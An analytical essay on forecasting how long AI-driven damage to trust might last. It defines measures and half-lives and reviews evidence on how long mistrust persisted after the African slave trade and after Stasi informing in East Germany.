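# How long trust shocks persist, and what that implies for forecasting AI-driven epistemic damage

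## What a forecast of lasting damage to trust must state

A trust shock is an event or period that lowers trust below the level it would otherwise have had. Economists, historians and political scientists have looked for traces of such shocks in later surveys and behaviour, and some report that distrust outlived its cause by decades or even centuries. Their best-known cases are the African slave trade, the informers of the Stasi (the secret police of communist East Germany) and the medieval pogroms against Jews. If convincing fakes in synthetic media (images, audio, video or text that AI makes or alters) and automated deception lower trust, how long will the loss last?

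Published answers to how long damage to trust lasts range from "hardly at all" to "for good", and many are too vague to be proved wrong. A forecaster who wants to do better has to define some terms before estimating any numbers.

### Kinds of trust

In a chapter on trust, Yann Algan follows the OECD's guidelines on measuring trust and defines it as a belief that another person or institution will live up to one's expectations of good behaviour. He separates trust between individuals from trust in institutions, which is important when forecasting lasting damage to trust.

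Generalised trust is the belief that one can rely on most people, including strangers. The General Social Survey in the United States, the World Values Survey and the European Social Survey all measure it by asking respondents nearly the same question, whether most people can be trusted or you can't be too careful. Institutional trust is confidence in a particular institution or type of institution, such as a government, a court or the press. Since the 1970s, the American polling company Gallup has asked people how much trust they have in newspapers, television and radio to report the news fully, accurately and fairly.

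Trust in a single newspaper or channel is narrower still and can move differently from trust in "the news". The Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026) covers 48 national markets. After three years at 40%, the share of people who trust the news most of the time fell to 37%, the lowest since the series began in 2015. The most widely used brands held up better, and in the five countries with the steepest falls, no single brand lost nearly as much trust as the news in general. A forecast that trust in news will drop and a forecast that trust in the main broadcaster will hold can therefore both be right.

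The historical studies deal largely with trust or hostility between people, while most surveys relevant to AI deception are about news. Applying a duration from the historical studies to news therefore requires an argument that it carries over.

Trustworthiness is different from all of these because it is a quality of the person or institution being trusted, not an attitude of the person who trusts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on trust calls trust well-grounded when it is placed in someone who deserves it, which is not guaranteed. Saad (2026), in *U.S. Media Trust*, reports that Gallup's measure of trust in the media rose slightly in September 2026 from a record low the year before, mainly because of Republicans. Fischer (2026), in *Republicans' trust in media makes sharp comeback*, reports that trust rose from 8% to 22% among Republicans in twelve months and slipped from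 51% to 50% among Democrats. A change in the reliability of American journalism is unlikely to explain why trust nearly tripled in one party and barely moved in the other. Emily Bell, in the Columbia Journalism Review's *The trust trap* (2026), argues that trust is a poor measure of journalism's quality because public trust in an outlet falls when populist governments deride it, however strong its reporting.

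### Damage, and distrust that is not damage

The harm worth forecasting is epistemic damage, a lasting loss in people's ability to form true beliefs. A lower trust score is not in itself a harm if trust and quality can each fall without the other. Epistemic damage takes three forms, which need separate measures.

People may believe fakes. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, had 165 people sort images into real and AI-generated, 20 at a time, from a pool of 120. They got 54% right, barely better than chance, and practice helped little. Pavão deliberately chose difficult images, so the error rate is higher than it would be for everyday material. Mistaking a synthetic portrait for a photograph also doesn't necessarily give someone a false belief about the world.

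People may also doubt what is real. The familiar worry is the liar's dividend, the benefit a guilty person gains by dismissing real evidence as fake. DevelopmentAid's *When seeing isn't believing* describes it as one of the subtler effects of synthetic media, and experimenters have tested whether such dismissals work. General anxiety about fakes is easier to survey. The Reuters Institute found 62% of people worried about fake news online in 2026, up four points in a year, with rises of at least four points in every Western European market. People who worry about fakes may still judge any given video quite well.

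People may instead stop following the news. In the same survey, 42% said they sometimes or often avoid it, up from 29% in 2017, and the share with a strong interest in it fell from 59% to just under 46% between 2021 and 2026. Avoidance did not rise overall in 2026, but it jumped in Denmark and Norway, where the Institute points to the crisis over Greenland and, in Norway, to heavy coverage of scandals around the crown princess. Withdrawal is a loss of knowledge whatever causes it, but whether AI causes it is a separate question.

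Reducing one of these forms can increase another. A viewer who disbelieves every video won't be fooled by fake ones, but will also reject all the genuine ones. A forecast that measures only how often people believe fakes would count that as an improvement.

Some distrust is simply correct. Call a fall in trust warranted when it matches a real fall in reliability. The Reuters figures suggest how this might happen on a large scale: only 22% of people trust the news they find on social media and 20% trust answers from AI chatbots, and a growing share of people get their news in those places. Suppose a woman who used to watch a public broadcaster now gets her news from a video feed full of invented stories. Asked by a pollster, she says that she trusts the news less than she did. She is right. To talk her back up to her old level of trust, while she goes on watching the feed, would leave her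 with more false beliefs than she has now. The feed may well be doing her harm, but her distrust of it is what limits the harm. (The Institute measured how far people trust these platforms, and how accurate the platforms are is something a forecaster would have to check separately.)

*The Generative AI Paradox* (Ferrara, 2026) raises a harder case, in which societies may rationally discount digital evidence altogether if fakes become common enough. Each person's doubt would be warranted, yet a genuine recording of a crime would convince nobody. The definition still works here, but only if the forecaster scores how well people can tell what happened. How trusting they feel is a weak proxy for this.

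### Three paths after a shock

The gap here means the difference between trust after a shock and the trust expected without it. Researchers usually express it in standard deviations (sd), a measure of how widely people's answers vary. If about a third of people answer yes to a yes-or-no question, one standard deviation is 47 percentage points, so a gap of 0.1 sd is a little under five points and a gap of 0.4 sd is about 19.

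The gap can close as people forget, die or find that strangers and newspapers are reliable after all. It can stay the same size, which is a permanent drop. Or the cause can continue, so that each year brings new damage as well as recovery, which is standing pressure. Gallup's *Trust in Media at New Low of 28% in U.S* (2025) presents a series with stretches that resemble each path. Confidence fell sharply during the 2016 election campaign and was back at 45% two years later, which looks like a gap closing. It fell to 44% in 2004 and has not reached a majority since, which looks like a permanent drop, but it also kept falling afterwards, which fits standing pressure better. A single trend line is therefore rarely enough to tell which path a society is on.

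For a gap that closes, the simplest description is a half-life, the time in which half of the gap disappears:

gap after *t* years = first gap × (1/2)^(*t* / half-life)

If a shock opens a gap of 0.4 sd with a half-life of 10 years, the gap halves twice in 20 years, leaving 0.4 × (1/2)² = 0.1 sd. With other half-lives, the same initial gap would leave a very different amount after 20 years.

| Half-life | Gap after 2 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
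|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.20 sd | 0.01 sd | 0.00 sd |
| 10 years | 0.35 sd | 0.20 sd | 0.10 sd |
| 50 years | 0.39 sd | 0.35 sd | 0.30 sd |
| Permanent drop | 0.40 sd | 0.40 sd | 0.40 sd |

The formula can also give the half-life from two measurements. If the gap is 0.4 sd at first and 0.3 sd five years later, the half-life is about 12 years.

The two-year column shows a gap of only 0.05 sd between a half-life of 10 years and a permanent drop. The difference between two polls of 1,000 people each has a sampling error of about 0.045 sd, so early polling can rule out a very quick recovery but cannot distinguish a slow recovery from none. By year ten the gap is 0.2 sd, which is easy to detect. The main reason to consult older shocks is that convincing synthetic media have been widespread for only a few years.

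The formula holds only if the same fraction of the gap closes every year, but a real gap might close quickly at first and then stop closing. The formula also assumes that the cause of the damage has ended. CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect* (2026) reports an estimate by Hany Farid, an expert on digital manipulation, that half of the content widely viewed on the internet is fake. The estimate is rough, but if it is close to correct, AI deception is a continuing source of damage rather than a single shock. If that damage continues at a steady rate, the gap approaches the level where each year's new damage equals that year's recovery. A shorter half-life makes this lasting gap smaller, but trust still does not return to normal.

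### Two rival forecasts

Ferrara expects lasting harm, with a "progressive erosion of shared epistemic ground" and a decay in institutions' ways of checking facts as fakes become cheap to make and hard to audit. He also describes a continuing "epistemic tax" on commerce and government. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds a reason the damage might compound: once people stop trusting the means of verification, verification helps them less just when they need it more.

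By contrast, the philosopher Joshua Habgood-Coote argues in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Apocalypse* (2023) that deepfakes (AI-made or AI-altered recordings) look much less alarming once we see how far social norms support our reliance on recordings, and that the history of doctored photographs offers real precedents. *Deepfakes and the History of Faked Photography*, a post on a Cardiff University blog, says that the apocalypse that seemed imminent in 2018 has not arrived.

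These claims can hardly be scored against each other as they stand. Ferrara does not say how large the erosion will be or when it will happen. Habgood-Coote does not predict a recovery by any particular year, and we can only infer from his argument that he expects a small gap or a short half-life. Both sides could claim that a three-point fall lasting thirty years supports their view.

### From a claim to a question

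Someone who says only that AI will destroy trust might mean Americans' trust in the news. The population would then be U.S. adults, and the measure could be Gallup's, which counts everyone who reports a great deal or a fair amount of trust.

A forecast must name the survey question it will be judged by, because different measures of trust in news can move in opposite directions in the same year. In 2026 Gallup's figure rose from 28% to 33%. *Americans’ Trust in Information From News Organizations Has Risen* (Eddy, 2026) reports a rise from 56% to 62% for national news organisations on the Pew Research Center's question. The Reuters Institute, which did its fieldwork early in the year, found American trust in news down five points to 25%. The surveys differed in wording and month, and a forecaster who had specified only a "survey of trust in news" could have claimed to be right whether the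 prediction was a rise or a fall. Pew's figure also fluctuates. It was 59% in September 2024, 67% in March 2025 and 56% in September 2025, so a predicted fall of five points on that measure could come true by chance.

The forecast must also state its baseline, the path that trust would have taken without the AI shock. Gallup recorded between 68% and 72% in the 1970s, then took no further reading until 1997, when the figure was 53%. The fall from there to 33% in 2026 is about 0.7 points a year, and five more years at that pace would bring trust to roughly 30% in 2031. A baseline drawn from 45% in 2018 to 28% in 2025 falls 2.4 points a year, which would take trust from 33% to about 21% over the same five years. The first baseline is better because it uses nearly three decades of readings, while the second runs from a peak to a trough. But it is most important that the forecaster choose one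 in advance, because an analyst who chose afterwards could add or remove nine points of apparent AI damage by switching baselines.

A threshold of 20% in 2031 is ten points, or about 0.2 sd, below the slower baseline. Forecasters can estimate the probability that 20% or fewer of the American adults Gallup polls in September 2031 will express a great deal or a fair amount of trust in the mass media. A platform such as Metaculus, which keeps score for thousands of forecasters according to its *FAQ*, could grade their answers. The forecast question should also specify how it will be resolved if Gallup changes the wording or drops the item.

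The forecast still leaves out AI. Republicans' trust moved by 14 points in a single year, very probably for political reasons, and a similar swing in the other direction could move the total much of the way to the threshold without any deepfakes. To attribute a decline to AI, the forecaster also has to name a comparison, such as a country, an age group or a kind of news that synthetic media reached less, where trust should have fallen less.

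Forecasts of recovery must state all the same things, and they more often go wrong on the baseline. If AI deception lowers American trust in the media and Gallup then finds it at 30% in 2031, trust will be three points lower than in 2026. It will still have recovered completely relative to the slower baseline, which falls to 30% by then even without the deception.

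## The slave trade and mistrust in Africa

*The Slave Trade and the Origins of Mistrust in Africa* provides perhaps the most influential evidence that mistrust can outlive its cause by a century. In it, the economists Nunn and Wantchekon (2011) found that Africans trust other people less today if their ethnic group lost many members to the transatlantic and Indian Ocean slave trades. This is a persistence study, which relates present attitudes to an event in the distant past, in this case by comparing ethnic groups that suffered from it to different degrees. Many later studies use the same method and have the same weaknesses, so understanding this one helps in judging the others.

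### Why the trade might have taught mistrust

The trade lasted more than 400 years. At first, armies and raiding parties from outside the community took nearly all the captives, but later the danger came from inside as well. Merchants paid for captives in guns and iron weapons, so people who feared capture could partly protect themselves by kidnapping or tricking others. The chronicler André Alvares de Almada described how the Beafares, who lived near the ports of what is now Guinea-Bissau, sheltered travellers from the interior, invited them after a few days to a party on board a ship, and sold them there.

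In the 1840s a German missionary, Sigismund Koelle, asked 144 former slaves in Freetown, Sierra Leone, how they had lost their freedom. Kidnappers had taken just over 40% of them, and just under 25% were captives of war. Relatives or friends had sold almost 20%. The remaining 16% had been enslaved through the courts, where accusations of witchcraft, theft or adultery were a common way of obtaining slaves.

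Nunn and Wantchekon hypothesize that where people sold their neighbours into slavery, wary people did better than trusting ones, so mistrust spread as a rule of thumb. In their account, parents kept teaching it to their children even after the trade ended. Mistrust was warranted while the trade lasted, because other people really were dangerous, so it counts as damage only if it outlived that danger.

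### From shipping records to survey answers

The evidence on present attitudes comes from the 2005 round of Afrobarometer, which surveyed representative samples of adults in 17 sub-Saharan countries. About 20,000 respondents from 185 ethnic groups rated their trust in relatives, neighbours, their local council, people of their own ethnic group and people of other groups, from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("a lot"). None of these five items is the usual question about generalised trust, though the one on other ethnic groups is the closest. Bertocchi, Dimico and Tedeschi (2025) argue in *Strangers and Foreigners* that groups with heavier losses to the slave trade also distrust strangers more, and that this affects their views on granting citizenship to foreigners.

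No official counted slaves by ethnic group, so the two economists estimated the numbers. They split the total shipped from each part of the coast among ethnic groups, using surviving records of slaves' ethnic identities, which cover about 80,000 people taken across the Atlantic and 21,000 across the Indian Ocean. They then divided each group's losses by its land area and took the logarithm of the result, because a few groups had lost far more people than the rest.

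Their regression, a method for estimating how one thing varies with another while holding other things constant, has this form:

trust = country level + β × slave exports + other characteristics + error

β is the difference in trust associated with one more unit of slave exports. The other characteristics include age, sex, education, occupation, religion, living conditions and the ethnic mix of the district. Because the regression gives each country its own baseline level of trust, it compares Ghanaians only with other Ghanaians. If the slave trade lowered everyone's trust in Ghana equally, β would not reflect that decline. Similarly, a study of AI deception that compared people within one country would not capture a shared decline in trust if they had all seen about the same number of fakes.

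Slave exports and trust both have a standard deviation (sd) close to one on these scales, so β is roughly an effect in standard deviations. Among people from a group with exports one sd higher, trust is lower by between 0.10 sd (trust in other ethnic groups) and 0.16 sd (trust in neighbours). On a yes-or-no question to which a third of people say yes, a difference of 0.16 sd would be seven or eight percentage points.

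That is a noticeable difference between groups, but it is little help in predicting any one person's trust. Leaving aside differences between countries, all the variables explain 5.4% of the variation in trust in neighbours. Slave exports account for 16–27% of that 5.4%, or about 1 to 1.5% of all the variation.

Colonial rule followed the slave trade and may have weighed most heavily on the same peoples, so it could have produced the link instead. When Nunn and Wantchekon added controls for malaria, early cities, colonial railways, explorers' routes and missions, the estimate for trust in neighbours grew from 0.16 to 0.20 sd. They also calculated that unmeasured causes would have to be 2.6 to 11.5 times as strong as the measured ones to explain the whole link, depending on the kind of trust and the set of controls. They based this on how much the estimate moved when they added the measured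 causes. The result is reassuring if the measured causes are a fair guide to the unmeasured ones, but this can't be checked.

### Distance from the coast as an instrument

A harder objection is that some peoples may have already been mistrustful in 1400, sold more captives for that reason, and stayed mistrustful since. No control variable can rule this out, because nobody surveyed trust in 1400.

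Economists handle such problems with an instrument, a variable that affected how hard the shock hit each group but has no other connection with the outcome. Nunn and Wantchekon used the distance from each group's historical homeland to the sea. Merchants bought slaves at the coast, so peoples who lived near it lost more members whatever their temperament. The calculation first predicts each group's slave exports from its distance to the coast and the control variables. It then relates trust today to those predicted exports, which exclude any effect of the group's own temperament on its losses.

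With this method, the estimated loss of trust is 0.17 to 0.25 standard deviations, and 0.245 for trust in neighbours. These figures are somewhat larger than the ordinary estimates, but the difference is not statistically significant.

The method fails if living near the sea affects trust other than through the slave trade. Coastal peoples fish more, live further from the old trade routes across the Sahara, and met Europeans earlier. The results barely changed when the economists controlled for these differences. They also looked outside Africa, where coastal people should also be less trusting if the sea itself were the cause. They found no reliable link between trust and distance from the coast in ten Asian countries, or in a survey sample from Chile, Norway, Sweden and the United Kingdom. In Nigeria, which that survey also covered, people who lived further inland were more trusting. This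 comparison is the most persuasive part of the study, although it cannot exclude a cause specific to African coasts, such as harsher colonial rule there.

The instrument also has to predict slave exports well, and on this test the study looks weaker than it did in 2011. The usual measure is the F-statistic, and economists worry when it falls below about 10 because the second-stage estimate becomes erratic. *Testing Whether Flexible Controls Change the IV Estimate* (2026) reports an F-statistic above 1,200 when every respondent counts separately, but only 17 after allowing for the fact that all members of an ethnic group share the same slave-export figure. About half of what remains, with a wide margin of error, is smooth variation across the map, which could be linked to trust for many reasons. Once the regression controls flexibly for latitude and longitude, the F-statistic drops to 2.4.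 The estimate for trust in neighbours falls only from 0.243 to 0.190, but the estimates for other kinds of trust fall by as much as half.

With an F-statistic of only 2.4, the instrument adds little to the case for a causal effect. The ordinary correlation is more robust. *Lasso under Multi-way Clustering* (2019) re-estimated it for trust in neighbours with a more flexible set of controls and got similar results. But the argument that the slave trade caused the difference in trust has weakened, and it now depends more on the historical record and the comparison with other continents.

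*Persistence* (2023), a critical review of seven persistence studies, found a second weakness. Its author estimated the effect on trust in neighbours with the same instrument, also holding constant the history of the place where each respondent lives now, and got a loss of 0.10 sd. Without respondents from Benin, Ghana and Nigeria, the loss shrank to 0.03 sd, which is indistinguishable from zero. The author still accepts the result, on the grounds that these three countries supply a quarter of the sample. But a smaller sample would mainly make the estimate less precise, and here precision hardly changed while the estimate itself fell by two-thirds. It is safer to read the finding as one about part of West Africa than about the continent. (Nearby groups also resemble each other for many reasons, which can make a link of this kind look stronger than it is.)

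### People who moved

If the effect is real, people might mistrust others because their parents taught them to, or because the slave trade ruined local courts and councils and their neighbours can still cheat them without being punished. The difference matters to a forecaster because better institutions could quickly end the second kind of mistrust but not the first.

Nunn and Wantchekon separated the effects of upbringing and institutions by studying the 45% of respondents who live outside their ethnic group's historical homeland. For example, a woman whose ancestors belonged to a heavily raided people might live in a town that raiders seldom reached. She would still be influenced by her upbringing, but she would live under the town's institutions instead of those of her ancestral homeland. She should be about as trusting as her neighbors if only institutions matter, but warier than they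 are if upbringing matters.

The economists included the histories of both the respondent's ethnic group and the place where the respondent lives in the regression. The group's history has an effect of 0.18 standard deviations on trust in neighbours, compared with 0.045 for the place's history. Across the five kinds of trust, the effect of the group's history is two to four times as large as that of the place's history.

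This is good evidence that people keep some of their mistrust when they move, but it may overstate how much. A place's history only roughly measures how honest its courts and councils are today, and a rough measure tends to make the influence of place look smaller than it is. People who move are also unusual, as they more often live in ethnically mixed cities. And the mistrust may be inherited biologically rather than taught by parents. Nunn and Wantchekon acknowledge that slavers may have caught more of the trusting people, so that more of the wary ones had descendants, which would produce the same pattern if trust is partly hereditary.

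The results differ for trust in local councils. Respondents from heavily raided groups were more likely to call their councillors corrupt and to say that they don't listen. When the economists held these opinions constant, the link between slave exports and trust in the council halved, from 0.14 to 0.07 standard deviations. If the councillors are worse, about half of the mistrust is warranted and reflects lasting damage to the institutions. If mistrustful people judge their councillors more harshly, the warranted share is smaller. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations, although also controlling for whether a village had piped water, electricity, sewage, a clinic and a school made almost no further difference.

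### Why one survey gives no half-life

The survey shows that some mistrust remained in 2005, about 105 years after the end of the period the slave export figures cover. This is not enough to conclude that mistrust lasts for centuries. A forecaster can't calculate a half-life from it either, because nobody measured how large the gap in trust was at the start.

If each standard deviation of slave exports was associated with a full standard deviation less trust around 1900, the gap has since shrunk from 1 sd to 0.16 sd. That is about 2.6 halvings in 105 years, or one about every 40 years. If the gap was 0.5 sd at first, it has halved 1.6 times, or once every 64 years. If it was 0.16 sd all along, it has not faded.

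The starting date is just as uncertain. Nunn (2011), in *Empirical Evidence on the Long-Term Impacts of Africa's Slave Trades*, gives totals by century for the Atlantic trade. Ships carried about 9 million of the 12.7 million captives before 1800, most of them in the eighteenth century. For many groups the worst of the trade was over long before 1900, and dating the shock earlier makes every estimated half-life longer.

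| Gap at the start | Halvings to reach 0.16 sd | Half-life if recovery began in 1900 | Half-life if it began in 1800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 sd | 2.6 | 40 years | 78 years |
| 0.5 sd | 1.6 | 64 years | 125 years |
| 0.16 sd | 0 | no decay | no decay |

The 2005 answers therefore fit a half-life of 40 years and a permanent loss equally well, and set no upper limit on the half-life. But if the effect is causal, and recovery began around 1900 and continued at a steady rate, half-lives much below 40 years are hard to believe. A shorter half-life implies a larger initial gap, and a gap of 1 sd is already extreme. If people otherwise differed in trust as much as they do now, a gap of that size would mean slave exports explained about half of the variation in trust between them, against 1 to 1.5% in 2005.

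Nunn and Wantchekon leave open whether the effect is permanent. One of their explanations for its persistence is that societies settle into a lasting state of low trust, in which weak institutions and bad behaviour sustain each other. Another is that the effects may be temporary and "will die out in the long run", but are still wearing off because the shock lasted over 400 years and ended little more than 100 years before the study. They cite the gradual convergence of East and West German opinion since 1990 as a sign of how slowly attitudes change.

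Comparing different studies doesn't supply the missing number either. *Persistence* plots the size of the effect in each of the seven studies against the time elapsed and finds no clear relation. Seven studies of different shocks and outcomes were very unlikely to show one. *Persistence* concludes that whether such effects stay constant or fade is an open question.

### Later surveys

A second survey of the same groups could in principle reveal the rate of decay, but the 2008 Afrobarometer survey came too soon after the 2005 one. With a half-life of 40 years, a gap of 0.160 sd in 2005 would have shrunk only to 0.152 sd by 2008, a change far too small to detect. Deconinck and Verpoorten (2013), in *Narrow and scientific replication*, repeated the original analysis with identical results, then confirmed the finding in the 2008 survey, which added two countries and more ethnic groups. This makes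 it less likely that the 2005 result was an accident of one sample.

In the next replication, *The Slave Trade and the Origins of Mistrust in Africa*, which has the same main title as the original, Zanella (2025) reproduced the 2005 results exactly. But he failed to replicate some of the original article's central findings in surveys carried out after it appeared in 2011. His data files, in *Replication package for Zanella, G. (2025)*, run from the third Afrobarometer round, in 2005, to the eighth, which finished in the early 2020s.

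A steady fading of mistrust is unlikely to explain this. With a half-life of 40 years, the 2005 gap of 0.16 sd in trust in neighbours would still have been about 0.12 sd in 2020, large enough to detect clearly with the 2005 margin of error. For a survey of the same precision to miss the gap, the half-life would have to be about 12 years. At that rate, the initial gap in 1900 would have been nearly 70 standard deviations, which is impossible on a scale with four answers.

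If the link with trust in neighbours did vanish from the later surveys, steady fading was not the cause. Recovery may have sped up suddenly after 2008, perhaps as people moved to cities and mixed. The later surveys may also have reached different people or worded the questions differently. A third possibility is that the original estimate was too high, inflated by chance or by the particular mix of countries in 2005, which would fit its dependence on Benin, Ghana and Nigeria. A forecaster should take this third possibility seriously, because it would mean that even the 0.16 sd in the half-life calculation is too large.

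FORRT's replication database lists two replications of *The Slave Trade and the Origins of Mistrust in Africa*, both successful, but leaves out Zanella's, so anyone who looks the study up there may never learn of the problem.

One of those two successes, *Modern Slavery and Mistrust* (Cao and Rusch, 2025), concerns present-day human trafficking. It compared regions within Romania and within India and found that people trust each other less where trafficking claims more victims. This supports the first half of Nunn and Wantchekon's hypothesis, that a trade in people goes together with mistrust among those who live near it. It can't support the second half, that the mistrust survives the trade, because trafficking continues in both countries and is therefore standing pressure, in the terms of the previous section. Causation could also run the other way, since traffickers may do better where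 people already keep to themselves and nobody reports them.

To find where the effect is concentrated, Berggreen and Gokmen (2024), in *Heterogeneous Effects of the Slave Trade on Mistrust in Africa*, reproduced the 2005 results and then divided the ethnic groups by whether they had practised slavery themselves before colonisation. Among those that had, each standard deviation of slave exports goes with 0.14 sd less trust in relatives and 0.16 sd less in neighbours. Among the others there is no significant effect. The link also appears only among peoples near the old slave routes across the Sahara, and disappears for those more than three weeks' travel from the trading towns. Berggreen and Gokmen describe these results as correlations. Dividing a sample in several ways will also produce some differences by chance.

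The link was strongest among peoples who still kept slaves when Europeans arrived. If this pattern is real, it also changes the half-life calculation. Where local slavery continued after slave exports stopped, people still had reason to fear their neighbours, so trust could not begin to recover until local slavery ended. If it ended around 1930, for example, the gap has had 75 years to close, and an initial gap of 1 standard deviation would imply a half-life of 28 years instead of 40. The mistrust would then have persisted partly because the danger lasted longer than the export records suggest.

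All of this research on Africa relies on what people tell interviewers. In *Historical Legacies, Slavery, and Trust*, Casari, Fabbri and Limata (2025) have registered an experiment that pays people according to how they behave. It is due to end on 31 December 2026. They plan to recruit about 600 people from the territory of a former African kingdom and the communities it raided. Some descend from raided families, some from captives who stayed in the kingdom and some from slave owners. In each game, one player receives five coins and either keeps them or sends them all to a partner whose family background the player knows. If the player sends the coins, the experimenters quadruple them and the partner decides how much to return. Each participant plays three times, once with a partner from each group.

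The design can distinguish general mistrust from mistrust of particular families. The researchers expect descendants of the raided to trust descendants of captives more than descendants of slave owners. If descendants of the raided otherwise trust people normally, then the slave trade left a narrower mistrust than the culture of mistrust that Nunn and Wantchekon describe, and the case is a poorer guide to how a shock affects trust in people generally.

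## Stasi informers and trust in East Germany

East Germany offers a better chance of estimating the half-life of a trust shock than Africa, where surveys could not yield one because nobody measured trust when the slave trade ended. The Berlin Wall fell in November 1989, and protesters were soon occupying the Stasi's offices. By June 1990 the German Socio-Economic Panel, which interviews the same households every year, had begun interviewing East Germans. Researchers therefore know when the shock ended and can follow the same people afterwards.

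Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2021), in *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, found that East Germans from places with more informers trusted other people and institutions less after reunification. They also earned less and were more often out of work. Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2019), the last working paper before publication, describes the method in detail, and the published article kept its main estimates.

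### How informing worked

In the 1980s the Stasi had about 85,000 regular employees and 142,000 unofficial informers, or roughly 0.5% and 0.84% of the population. Informers were ordinary people who kept their jobs and secretly reported on friends, neighbours and colleagues. Stasi officers chose them, usually turned away volunteers, and met them regularly in secret. In an earlier draft, Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2016) report that informers signed written agreements with the Stasi, and that 23% of informers surveyed in 1967 said pressure had played a part in their recruitment. Their 2019 version describes outright compulsion as very rare. Many informers therefore acted out of conviction or for personal advantage when they reported on people who trusted them.

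A student could lose a university place or a worker a promotion because of an informer's report, and the relatives of suspected dissidents often got into trouble too. The Stasi also spread stories about its targets that contained enough truth to sound credible. East Germans knew about the informers but rarely knew who they were, so even people nobody informed on had reason to be careful. As in the African villages where neighbours sold each other to slavers, the danger came from acquaintances. The informers worked for the state, so they also gave people grounds to distrust it.

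This distrust was warranted while the Stasi existed. Whatever remained after 1990 may be damage.

### Comparing neighbours across a district border

Lichter and colleagues measured the number of active informers in each county as a share of its population, averaged over 1980–88. The share was 0.38% in the average county and ranged from 0.12% to 1.03%. The standard deviation was 0.14 percentage points, or about one extra informer for every 700 people.

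Contrary to expectation, a simple comparison of counties shows that people from counties with more informers trust strangers slightly more, by 0.07 standard deviations for each standard deviation of informer density. But informer density was higher in farming counties with few inhabitants, where people may trust each other more for other reasons.

A border comparison reduces this problem by comparing only neighbouring places under different authorities. In 1952 the East German government divided the country into districts. These had no power to make laws, but the Stasi let each of its district offices decide how to watch its territory. Neighbouring counties in different districts might therefore have similar towns and farms and the same laws, but different Stasi chiefs. The economists found 51 such pairs, covering 78 counties, and compared people within each pair. They classified people by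 where they lived in 1989, even if they had since moved.

The comparison works only if nothing else that affects trust changes at the border. The economists checked 19 characteristics of the counties, including industrial output in 1989 and the Nazi vote in 1933, and found no significant differences within pairs. The effect on trust was nearly the same as in the full sample for pairs whose counties had belonged to the same province before the war and so shared an older history.

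One county in a pair might still have had more informers because its people were already suspicious or rebellious. To deal with this, the economists used the average density of informers in the rest of the county's district as an instrument, since it reflects the district chief's policy more than the county's own character. Nunn and Wantchekon used distance from the coast in the same way. The district instrument's F-statistic in the trust analysis is 12, just above the usual threshold of 10.

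This design is better than a plain comparison of counties, but the trust result is fragile. Spying in neighbouring counties differed by an average of 0.149 percentage points across a district border, only modestly more than the 0.121 points within a district. The result also depends on the control variables. Comparing people within pairs gives a loss of trust of 0.04 sd, indistinguishable from zero. Adding the 19 county characteristics raises it to 0.09 sd, and the instrument raises it to 0.10. If the counties in each pair were alike, the controls should have changed the estimate little. Nineteen is also a lot of controls for 51 pairs.

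Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis, such as counting a different set of informers or using each county only once, give trust losses between 0.06 and 0.14 standard deviations. When the economists shuffled people's answers at random, about one shuffle in ten produced a link between informers and trust as strong as the real one.

### The size of the effects

The preferred estimates, which use both the border pairs and the instrument, are as follows.

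| Outcome | Years | Effect of one sd more informers |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in strangers | 2003, 2008 | −0.10 sd |
| Returning favours rather than taking revenge | 2005, 2010 | −0.18 sd |
| Intention to vote | 2005, 2009 | −0.11 sd (4.5 points) |
| Interest in politics | 1990–2010 | −0.26 sd |
| Taking part in politics | 1990–2010 | −0.18 sd |
| Monthly income of people in work | 1991–2010 | about −5% (€84) |
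| Share of time unemployed | 1991–2010 | +1.4 points |
| Chance of being self-employed | 1991–2010 | −1.6 points |

Respondents were asked whether it is better to be careful with strangers before trusting them. Only 12% of East Germans disagreed, so a 0.10 sd loss of trust means that the share disagreeing fell by about three percentage points. The question measures something close to generalised trust, although the Stasi's informers were mostly people their victims knew. If the estimate is right, people who had reason to fear their friends also became warier of strangers. The question doesn't measure how far they went on distrusting their friends.

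The evidence on institutional trust is more indirect. The economists infer it from voting and interest in politics, without asking people how much confidence they have in parliament or the courts. Voting does not always reflect trust, since a person who distrusts politicians may vote to remove them. The economists had no firm prediction about turnout, because memories of the Stasi might have led people to vote to keep socialists out of power.

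Lichter and colleagues argue that distrust came first and made people poorer, partly by discouraging them from investing in education. As evidence, they show that the effects of surveillance on political interest and participation appeared immediately after reunification, while those on income and unemployment became clear only in the mid-1990s. But the survey did not ask about trust in strangers until 2003. By then, people from heavily watched counties had had years of lower pay and more unemployment, which could have lowered their trust too. In that case, part of the 2003 gap came from continuing economic hardship and would be weak evidence of how long people remember an informer.

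Like the comparison of Ghanaians with other Ghanaians, the border comparison can't detect a loss of trust that was the same everywhere. One way to estimate the total loss is to extend the fitted line down to zero informers. The average East German lived in a county 2.84 standard deviations above zero, which would imply a total loss of trust of about 0.28 sd, or nine percentage points on the question about strangers. But no county had zero informers, so this estimate extrapolates well beyond the data. The economists used the same extrapolation to calculate that the Stasi could explain up to about half of the income gap between East and West, which seems too much given everything else that separated the two economies.

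### Whether the effect faded

Two surveys from different dates give conflicting evidence on whether the gap was closing, when each date is estimated separately using informer density in the rest of the district.

| Measure | Earlier effect | Later effect | Implied half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in strangers | −0.08 sd (2003) | −0.12 sd (2008) | none, the gap grew |
| Returning favours | −0.20 sd (2005) | −0.15 sd (2010) | 12 years |
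| Intention to vote | −0.10 sd (2005) | −0.11 sd (2009) | none, the gap grew |
| Actual turnout | −0.19 sd (1990) | −0.11 sd (2009) | 23 years |

The estimated effect on trust in strangers was larger in 2008 than in 2003, but the difference is well within the margin of error. Turnout covers the longest period and uses official election results, so it is the best of the four for estimating how fast the effect fades. But its two figures are uncertain enough to fit anything from a half-life of under ten years to no fading at all. Turnout also describes current residents, some of whom arrived after 1990. Interest in politics and participation held fairly steady from the mid-1990s to the early 2000s, then showed signs of recovery. By 2005, though, retirement and death had removed more than half of the original respondents.

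Very fast recovery is easier to rule out. The average trust effect of 0.10 sd was measured about 16 years after the Wall fell. If its half-life were five years, the effect would have been about 0.9 sd in 1989. Informer density would have explained nearly half of the variation in trust between people, which is hard to believe. A half-life of ten years implies an initial effect of 0.3 sd, which is large but possible. So if the effect is causal and faded steadily, its half-life was probably well over five years.

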